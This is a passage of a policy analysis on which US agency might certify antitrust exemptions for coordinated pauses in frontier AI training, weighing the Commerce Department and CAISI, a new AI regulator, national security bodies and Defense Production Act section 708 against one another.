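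The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued more broadly that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law about when to use it or by what standard, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to write the process into law, Defensemirror.com reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A certification statute could give Commerce the written standard, deadline and duty to explain itself that it lacked in June, but only for agreements between companies. It would not change the power to order a single company to withdraw a model.

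That power could also discourage companies from applying. In the running example, the first company would have to show Commerce its failed test, and the Department could immediately send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The public might well want that, but a company that expected it would hesitate to apply. Congress could bar Commerce from basing an export order on an application alone, much as the Schiff-Banks bill restricts the use of notices, but let it act on evidence from its own tests.

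### The September 29 Accord

The White House took a softer approach on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary Accord with the President on controlling their own systems. Its four layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), reports that the auditors are to judge whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies promised to keep their tools from hacking into other systems.

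On December 3, the White House gave the six companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The President said the Accord was "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train a model. The President's signature would not protect a joint halt, for the same reason that the oil companies lost in *Socony-Vacuum*.

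The auditors could still be useful to Commerce. By January each of the six companies should have an outside firm that knows its internal controls, and the certifier could ask that firm whether training had stopped. The certifier would first have to make sure that the firm could see the company's records of computing use, which would show whether a large training run was under way. An auditor hired to review safety controls may have no right to see those records. CAISI could require that access in its standards for approved auditors, if Congress gave it the job that OpenAI proposes.

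### Antitrust certificates for exporters

Commerce already issues antitrust certificates. Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, competitors that want to cooperate on exports can apply to the Secretary of Commerce for a "certificate of review". The Secretary sends the application to the Attorney General within seven days and can issue the certificate only if the Attorney General agrees that the plan meets the Act's four conditions. If either official later finds that the exporters no longer meet those conditions, the certificate is revoked. Northwest Fruit Exporters, a group that ships apples and cherries, has had a certificate since 1984.

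A certificate blocks criminal cases and triple damages under state and federal antitrust law for the conduct it describes. People injured by that conduct can still sue for their actual losses if they show that it broke the conditions.

Exporters deal with a department whose job is to help them sell, but antitrust prosecutors hold a veto. The veto matters a great deal because all four conditions concern competition, including one that forbids plans that would substantially lessen competition inside the United States. Commerce knows the trade, but the Justice Department's lawyers are the experts on the legal question. The Act is therefore a good precedent for having the two departments share a decision, but a weak one for letting Commerce decide alone.

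For AI, Congress could require both the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General to sign a certificate, with each judging different conditions. Commerce would use CAISI's evidence to determine whether the danger is real and whether the halt would reduce it. The Attorney General would review the effect on competition. To prevent the Attorney General from blocking a certificate through delay, Congress could treat silence as agreement after a few days.

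The 1982 procedure is also too slow for an emergency. The two departments ordinarily have 90 days to decide, and even an expedited certificate can't be issued until 30 days after Commerce announces the application in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Apple growers can plan around that delay, but in the running example the second company is two weeks from finishing its model.

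### Access that companies can withdraw

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements made with their developers in 2024 and 2026, so a company that disliked the center's findings could stop sending models. This is a weakness in today's testing, but it would matter less if CAISI were a certifier, because companies that want antitrust protection would have a reason to cooperate. Congress could make full access a condition of the certificate, so that a company that later withdrew access would lose its protection.

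CAISI would have difficulty assessing developers outside the agreement. Suppose a fourth American lab refuses to join and is a month behind the other three. To judge whether the halt will reduce the danger, the certifier needs to know what that lab's next model can do. CAISI lacks the FTC's power to study an industry, so Congress would have to give it a similar power or require the FTC to request the information on its behalf.

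Evaluating a model is also different from checking that companies have halted training. CAISI's agreements cover model access, joint research and information sharing. To catch a company training in secret, inspectors would need to see computing records and visit data centers, probably without much warning. Nothing in the center's record shows that it can do this work, though an agency with its own AI specialists is better prepared to start than one without them.

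### A measuring institute as regulator

NIST is a measurement laboratory that also helps industry write standards, most of which are voluntary. After the World Trade Center fell in 2001, NIST engineers spent years working out why. In 2005 they recommended changes to building codes, but other bodies had to decide whether to adopt them. Many scientists at NIST would regard this lack of enforcement power as an advantage, because companies can show their failures to people who cannot punish them. A developer that gives NIST a model with its safeguards removed is placing a similar trust in the agency.

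NIST has some experience issuing certificates. Since 1995, it and a Canadian agency have run a program that certifies encryption products. Private laboratories test each product, the two agencies review the results, and US federal agencies may use only certified products to protect sensitive data. CAISI could supervise AI evaluators in a similar way. But vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate, and a wait that long would make the certificate useless for a halt that must begin within days.

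Commerce as a whole has more regulatory experience than NIST. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides tens of thousands of export license applications a year and has agents who investigate violations. Congress could keep CAISI as the laboratory and give the legal decision to a separate office that has experience granting, refusing and revoking permission. The testers would then keep some of the companies' trust, though after June 2026 no developer is likely to see the two parts of the Department as unconnected.

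### Promoting industry and answering to the President

Congress has directed the Commerce Department to promote American business, and CAISI's official tasks reflect this. According to NIST's page on the center, they include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Officials with that mission might look for reasons not to certify a pause agreement that lets foreign rivals catch up.

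Commerce officials might also find it hard to refuse the largest American AI companies if those companies wanted a halt and promised to use the time to make their products more trusted abroad. Commerce could lean either way and still be promoting American industry, because the industry is divided. Chip makers lose sales when training stops, and small companies that build products on other companies' models want the next model soon.

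The President's control is easier to see. He can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce as freely as the Attorney General or, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, an FTC commissioner. But White House staff have also become directly involved in CAISI, the testing office. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with Commerce.

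Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now affect the center's findings, or that officials might tone them down to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A center with $10 million a year needs powerful support, but staff who report to the White House can hardly publish a finding that a halt is necessary when the President opposes one.

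CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If Commerce became the certifier, Congress could require CAISI to send its technical finding to the Secretary and the relevant committees on the same day, with any dangerous details in a classified annex. The Secretary could still refuse a certificate after CAISI found that the danger was real, but members of Congress would know that the refusal went against CAISI's evidence.

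## The case for a new AI regulator

Congress could create a regulator for frontier AI and let it hire the AI researchers, biologists and competition economists that a certifier would need. No existing agency employs all three. At a new agency, they could review each application together from the start.

The regulator's other powers might help as much as its staff. If companies needed its license to release a model, a company in the running example that secretly kept training during the halt would risk losing that license, whereas under antitrust law it would risk little. The regulator might also already have people inside the companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) lists independent monitors within AI companies among the "most promising suggestions" for regulation. Monitors who see a company's work all year would have a good chance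 of noticing a large training run that was supposed to have stopped.

The main proposals for a new AI regulator focus on what individual companies build and release, so Congress would have to add the job of certifying agreements among them.

### Aviation safety as a model

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results were bad enough. The tester could be a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

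Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency, which Anthropic does not name, could seek fines, stop a company from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for these remedies and let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on "its own assessment of risk".

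That limit would be a poor fit for a certifier, which has to judge for itself whether the danger is real. The remedies also apply only to deployment, not training. The agency could keep the first company's model off the market, but it could not stop the second company's training run, as the agreement in the example is meant to do.

Amodei's essay does not mention antitrust. The framework mentions it once, in a request for "antitrust carve-outs" for sharing intelligence about biological and similar threats. It separately asks for legal protection for developers who share defensive cyber research. Neither request covers a pause.

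When the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described its ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By October Anthropic seemed to want less. Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim thought the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law.

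### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent licensing body for AI in a short framework that did not mention antitrust. Two years later they introduced a more cautious bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, within 90 days of becoming law.

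The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires only participation, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test.

The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing and "a new agency". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no money for the program and contains no antitrust exemption. It does count a significant erosion of economic competition as a harmful AI incident, so the testers would have some reason to study markets, but only to look for damage that AI systems cause.

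In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

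### A board of experts

California came close to creating an expert commission in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, critical infrastructure security, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The bill did not mention antitrust or reserve a seat for an expert on competition.

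Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across the states, where the most ambitious bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Congress could copy the reserved seats and add one for a competition economist, but not the way members are appointed, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that congressional leaders may not appoint officials who enforce federal law. The President would probably choose all nine members of a federal board.

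### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December. Each would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on December 3, would require the regulator's approval before a company released an advanced model.
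- The revised FRONTIER Act, now from Trahan alone, has no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organizations to check the models.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI make each company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and keep to them.

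The comparison does not mention antitrust. Schiff also sponsors the July bill that exempts joint delays, but that bill would have companies send their notices to the Antitrust Division. If both bills passed, the officials who knew the most about the models might never see the agreements.

All three regulators would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, as CAISI does now. Their advantages over CAISI would be a statute, legal powers and presumably a larger staff. They would be no more independent of the President or of a department whose job is to promote American business.

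### Who runs it, and who can dismiss them

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives most of the work to one official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints. One person can decide overnight, which a halt may require. A commission would be slower, but it would produce the published dissents that the FTC's defenders value. The bill partly makes up for the lack of dissents with expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on which private evaluators to license. Congress could ask a similar panel to publish an opinion on each safety agreement.

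After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop the president from firing at will any official who licenses or fines companies. A fixed term offers little protection. The FAA administrator has a five-year term, but Michael Whitaker left about 15 months into his, on the day President Trump returned to office.

An advisory panel that only published technical findings would not be enforcing the law against anyone, so Congress could argue that its members may have protection. But if the statute required the regulator to follow those findings, the panel would in effect decide who gets a certificate, and the protection would be in doubt again.

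### Fees or appropriations

A new regulator funded by yearly appropriations would be as vulnerable to budget cuts as CAISI is now. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. That is ten times what Congress gave the center for fiscal 2026. Even with that authorization, Congress would still have had to vote for the funds each year.

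Fees are steadier, but if the certifier charged for each application, it would earn more when companies wanted to cooperate and less when they expected a refusal and stopped applying. A yearly charge on every large developer would bring in the same amount whatever the certifier decided. Labs outside the agreement would have to pay too, which seems fair if the regulator also tests their models.

Congress can lawfully give an agency permanent funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. In 2025, however, Congress cut the amount the bureau could draw by almost half. Permanent funding protects an agency from congressional delay, but a majority that dislikes the agency can still change the law.

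### Review by the courts

The existing proposals cover disputes between a developer and the government. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company that received an emergency order could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify it. The company could then challenge the order only in the federal district court in Washington and, on appeal, in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. That rule might have kept Commerce from using export law against Anthropic in June.

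Subscribers and smaller rivals lose the right to sue over the conduct a certificate covers, so they need a way to challenge it. Companies whose applications fail also need a way to challenge the decision. Judges would probably largely defer to the regulator on whether a danger is real, because the Supreme Court told courts in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) to be most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges would be stricter about what the exemption covers, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they interpret statutes without deferring to agencies.

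Congress should also say what happens if a court cancels a certificate three months into a halt. If the companies could lose their antitrust protection for those three months, their lawyers might tell them not to halt until every appeal was over.

### The years it would take

The best argument against waiting for a new agency is in Amodei's own essay, where he writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. Setting up the agency would then take more time. For example, President Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until July 2013.

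Governments can move faster after a shock. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the September 11 attacks, and within a year it had taken over passenger screening at the country's airports. But screeners are easier to find and train than people who can evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies pay those evaluators far more than a government can.

The bills set short deadlines. The July FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules. SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Private evaluators may not be ready by then. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must do the checking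 itself at first, because no private market for it exists yet.

Congress could avoid a gap before the new regulator opens by having the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General sign certificates together, as they do for exporters.

Even an established regulator could fall behind AI development if its statute limited its power to change which models it covers. The July FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold for covered models but not lower it, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a new act of Congress for any change. Anthropic expects that developers may need less compute over time to train a dangerous model. If so, the models that most need a halt could fall below the threshold and outside the regulator's authority.

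### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" and predicted that any AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", Kahn reported. He added that it would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Amodei had already written that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework fit that description, since a startup that earned $100 million a year and spent $300 million on research would not have to wait for testing and approval.

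Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI content. Neither point fully answers Sacks. A restaurant can open with the same menu after waiting a month for an inspection, but a model delayed that long may already have a better competitor when it is released. Labeling rules do not slow training. The complaint about queues is a fair objection to licensing, especially if the regulator has too few testers.

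Nobody needs a certificate to release a model, but the same biologists might have to examine both a model awaiting release and the failed test behind a proposed halt. If they took cases in order of arrival, the application for a halt could wait behind a dozen product launches. The statute could put emergency applications first. Fees could also pay for more testers, as drug companies' fees have paid for reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration since 1992.

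### Why a regulator with power to order a pause might still exempt one

Companies that obey a government order to stop need no antitrust exemption, and several bills would allow such orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress granted this power broadly and officials used it readily, an exemption for pauses would matter much less.

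But agreements could fill gaps that orders leave. An official who must justify an order at a hearing may wait for firm evidence, while companies can act on a worrying test result the same day. An emergency power is also meant for imminent danger. The second company's unfinished model has shown no dangerous capability, so a regulator might have no grounds to stop its training, but the company could still agree to halt.

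Rules also leave details open. Suppose that under SAFE, CAISI told every frontier developer to set a limit on how fast its models' capabilities may grow. A company with a strict limit would lose customers to one with a loose limit, so each would want to know the others' limits before choosing its own. If three of them agreed on the same limit, they would have agreed to restrict output, even though the law required each of them to have a limit. *Fisher v. City of Berkeley*, which protected landlords who obeyed a rent ceiling set by the city, would not clearly protect companies that set their limit together.

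The companies might have another defense. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit over how banks jointly sold new shares, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised that conduct and antitrust suits could conflict with its rules. AI companies could argue the same if a regulator had reviewed their common limit. They could not be sure of winning, though, and Congress often writes into regulatory laws that antitrust law still applies. A certificate would settle in advance whether the limit was exempt.

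Some supporters of regulation would dislike this arrangement. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The certifier could address part of that concern by approving only agreements that are at least as strict as the government's rule.

A regulator with both powers could also, as FTC chairman Ferguson fears, exempt three leading labs that agreed to halt and then order a fourth to stop even though it had refused to join them. Congress could require that any order against the fourth lab rest on evidence about that lab's own models.

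## The case for a national security body, and the cost of secrecy

Two of the certifier's five questions may depend on facts that no AI company has. The certifier may need to know who is trying to use a model as a weapon before it can decide whether a danger is real. It may also need to know what a foreign lab is training in secret before it can decide whether a halt would reduce that danger. US intelligence agencies collect such facts and show them only to people with security clearances.

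Suppose that in the running example an intercepted message shows that a group with a laboratory has been asking chatbots about the pathogen in the evaluator's test. A certifier who knew this would want the halt to start at once. If intercepts instead showed that a Chinese AI lab was three weeks from releasing a model with the same capability, the certifier might refuse to certify the halt because it would achieve much less.

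Publishing the reasons for a halt can also do harm. If a certificate identified the step in making the weapon that the model had explained correctly, readers would learn which model to steal and what to ask it.

These arguments support giving the certifier access to intelligence more than they support making an intelligence agency the certifier. The Justice Department's National Security Division has many lawyers with clearances, and CAISI already tests models in classified settings. But the agencies that gather secrets also control who sees them, so an outside certifier could not be sure of getting everything it needed within days.

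### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have given an example of how rivals might handle a dangerous discovery. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings.

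They did publish what most organizations need to know. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Anthropic had been much more open about similar work in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish the details at little risk.

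Secrecy caused problems in December. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the government coordinated their announcements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that the statement "strongly suggests" no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent, but outsiders could hardly conclude more than that without knowing which algorithms were weak.

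The companies did not need an antitrust exemption to warn the government or publish a statement together. But they also wrote that both are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which comes closer to a safety agreement. Readers of the statement cannot tell whether the companies decided this separately or together. It is lawful if each company decided on its own. If they decided together, they agreed on what their products will refuse to do, and a security researcher who pays for both might object.

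### Four possible certifiers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's, so it could check a claim about cryptography better than any other candidate. Under the June executive order, its director already decides which models count as covered frontier models. But the agency also gathers intelligence by exploiting flaws in other people's systems. In 2017 hackers published a stolen NSA tool for breaking into Windows, and within weeks criminals had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had reportedly known of the flaw for years. An NSA official asked to certify a halt over a similar flaw would have to weigh public safety against the flaw's value for gathering intelligence.

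The NSA is part of the **Defense Department**, which is also a large customer of the AI companies. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Pentagon staff would learn a lot about the models from these tests. But the Pentagon is a poor judge of whether its suppliers may stop work, because it is a customer waiting for their next model. It had also already labeled one of them, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk".

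The **Department of Homeland Security** has long helped companies warn each other about threats. Madhavi Singh wrote in the antitrust publication *ProMarket* that, under current plans, it would also supervise a center where companies exchange information about AI security. One of its agencies, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), ran an antitrust exemption during the pandemic. But like the NSA and the Pentagon, the department has few people who know how to measure harm to competition.

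An interagency committee could review safety agreements, much as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, including AI companies. The Treasury chairs the investment committee, and its members include the Justice, Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments. The Director of National Intelligence gives it a classified assessment of each deal. A similar committee for safety agreements could see the intelligence, CAISI's test results and the Antitrust Division's analysis together. It might be slow, since the investment committee has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation.

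Congress might also build on the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency group that mainly reports on the government's use of priority contracts. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would give the group a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI and cryptography, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The subcommittee would study these technologies but could not approve agreements.

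### How section 708 works

The President can already exempt some agreements between competitors on national defense grounds. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President broad powers over private industry, and section 708 of the Act covers "voluntary agreements" among companies. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, sets out this procedure:

1. The President finds that the country's defense, or its preparations for defense, may face a direct threat. The President can delegate this power to officials whom the Senate has confirmed. The official in charge of an agreement is its sponsor. Before approaching any company, the sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days in advance and get the Attorney General's approval.
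2. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs and that the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, attend. The sponsor announces each meeting in the *Federal Register* at least seven days ahead. Outsiders may submit their views and attend, unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets or similar material. The antitrust agencies receive a verbatim transcript.
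3. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must find that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" with less harm to competition or with no agreement at all. The Attorney General publishes that finding.
4. Once the agreement is in force, a federal employee attends every meeting held to carry it out. The companies keep records that the sponsor and both antitrust agencies can inspect. The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time.
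5. The agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General make their findings again.

A company that follows the agreement has a defense against civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law. It must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, that it followed the rules, and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. It loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws".

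The company is safer here than under the Schiff-Banks bill, where it has to prove its own good faith and exclusive purpose. Here the plaintiff would have to prove the bad purpose, so an email about giving the sales team time to catch up would do less damage.

Section 708 also provides a defense against some breach-of-contract suits. If the second company in the running example had promised a customer its new model by spring, it could argue that the halt had prevented delivery. The defense covers only action taken during an emergency, and the company would still have to limit the customer's losses.

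The sponsor and the Attorney General divide the work much as Commerce and Justice do for exporters. The sponsor decides whether the danger requires an agreement, and the Attorney General decides whether a narrower one would be enough. The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or segment. Three leading labs might count as a segment, but a smaller lab that wanted to join could use this rule to argue that it should be included.

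### The pandemic agreement and the Act's status today

On March 27, 2020, President Trump delegated his section 708 powers over the response to COVID-19 to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security. FEMA then drew up an agreement with companies that make and distribute medical supplies. It took effect on August 17, almost five months after the delegation. The distributors that asked the Justice Department for a business review letter received one in early April.

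The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress doubted FEMA was equipped to use the Act on its own or to coordinate other agencies' use of it. FEMA acknowledged that it may have had too few properly trained staff. An agency with no AI specialists would probably struggle more with AI agreements.

The delay matters less if the companies write their agreement before the emergency. The agreement in the running example names its trigger in advance, so a sponsor could approve it months before any model failed a test. The halt could then begin the day a model failed, as long as the approved text described the halt precisely. The FTC gives a similar example, in which shipping companies agree in advance to make ships available to the Defense Department in a military emergency.

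Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is in force and has no expiry date because it is one of four provisions that the Act's sunset clause does not cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the rest of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August text of a stopgap spending bill, and the President signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

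A lapse in the rest of the Act could still cause trouble for a voluntary agreement, because the definition of "national defense" is in a part that can expire. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025.

### Whether section 708 could cover a pause

Presidents have mostly used the Act to increase supplies of goods such as vaccines, minerals or ammunition. The FTC describes section 708 agreements as "aimed at solving production and distribution problems". A plaintiff would argue that an agreement to stop production does the opposite, and cite the section's heading, which mentions the "expansion of production capacity and supply".

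The companies could reply with an example from the Korean War. In 1951, to hold down inflation, competing banks and insurers agreed under section 708 to refuse loans for nonessential purposes, which meant selling less of their own product. Congress banned new credit agreements of this kind from July 1952 and removed the ban in 1969. The precedent is imperfect, because the 1950 Act gave the government specific powers over credit and has never mentioned AI.

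Section 708 is worded more broadly than it used to be. Until 2009, it tied agreements to preparedness programs and to expanding production beyond civilian needs. Congress replaced that wording with "national defense", which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A halt over biological weapons or cyberattacks fits that definition reasonably well, but a halt over self-improving AI would be harder to fit unless the sponsor could connect it to one of those purposes.

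A president who wanted a coordinated pause could arguably use section 708 to protect one without new legislation. The companies cannot use the section on their own, because its defense covers only agreements "initiated by the President", and President Trump opposes a slowdown.

### A testing framework that only the companies have seen

The administration has already shown how it handles AI oversight when national security officials are in charge. At the White House on August 4, 2026, it presented its framework for reviewing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to the framework, and the administration decided not to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses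 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The known details of the framework come from leaks. Nolan's sources said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The public does not know which "trusted partners" get early access. The government keeps a model in a high-security environment while reviewing it, and the developer's employees may have only limited access.

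Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them, and some could help an attacker. Secrecy is harder to justify for the definition of a covered model or the review procedure. Smaller labs worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and the labs cannot check what approval means. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work because outsiders could see and question its work.

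A national security certifier would probably treat antitrust certificates similarly. The consequences would be more serious because the certificates, unlike the voluntary testing framework, would take away some people's right to sue.

### Suing over a classified certificate

A subscriber who suspects a secret halt would first have to show that it exists. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance program because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. An AI subscriber would have a similar problem, because new models are often late and a delay would not show that there was a secret halt.

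If the suit got further, the companies would rely on a certificate they could not show the subscriber. The government can also keep evidence out of a civil case by claiming the state secrets privilege. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when three civilians died in the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

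It is unclear who would win a lawsuit if the certificate stayed secret. Section 708 requires the company to prove its defense, so a company that could not show the court the agreement might lose even if it had followed it. But judges have dismissed suits when secrecy kept the defendant from presenting a valid defense. If a judge did that here, the subscriber would lose even if the companies had gone far beyond the agreement. In criminal cases, a 1980 law lets judges replace a secret document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make a fair case. No comparable law covers civil suits in general, so Congress would have to write such a rule into the exemption.

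A competitor outside the agreement might sue the agency instead. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court would not review his decision, but held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A lab that had lost only an opportunity to compete would have a weaker claim to the same treatment, because Ralls was losing property it already owned.

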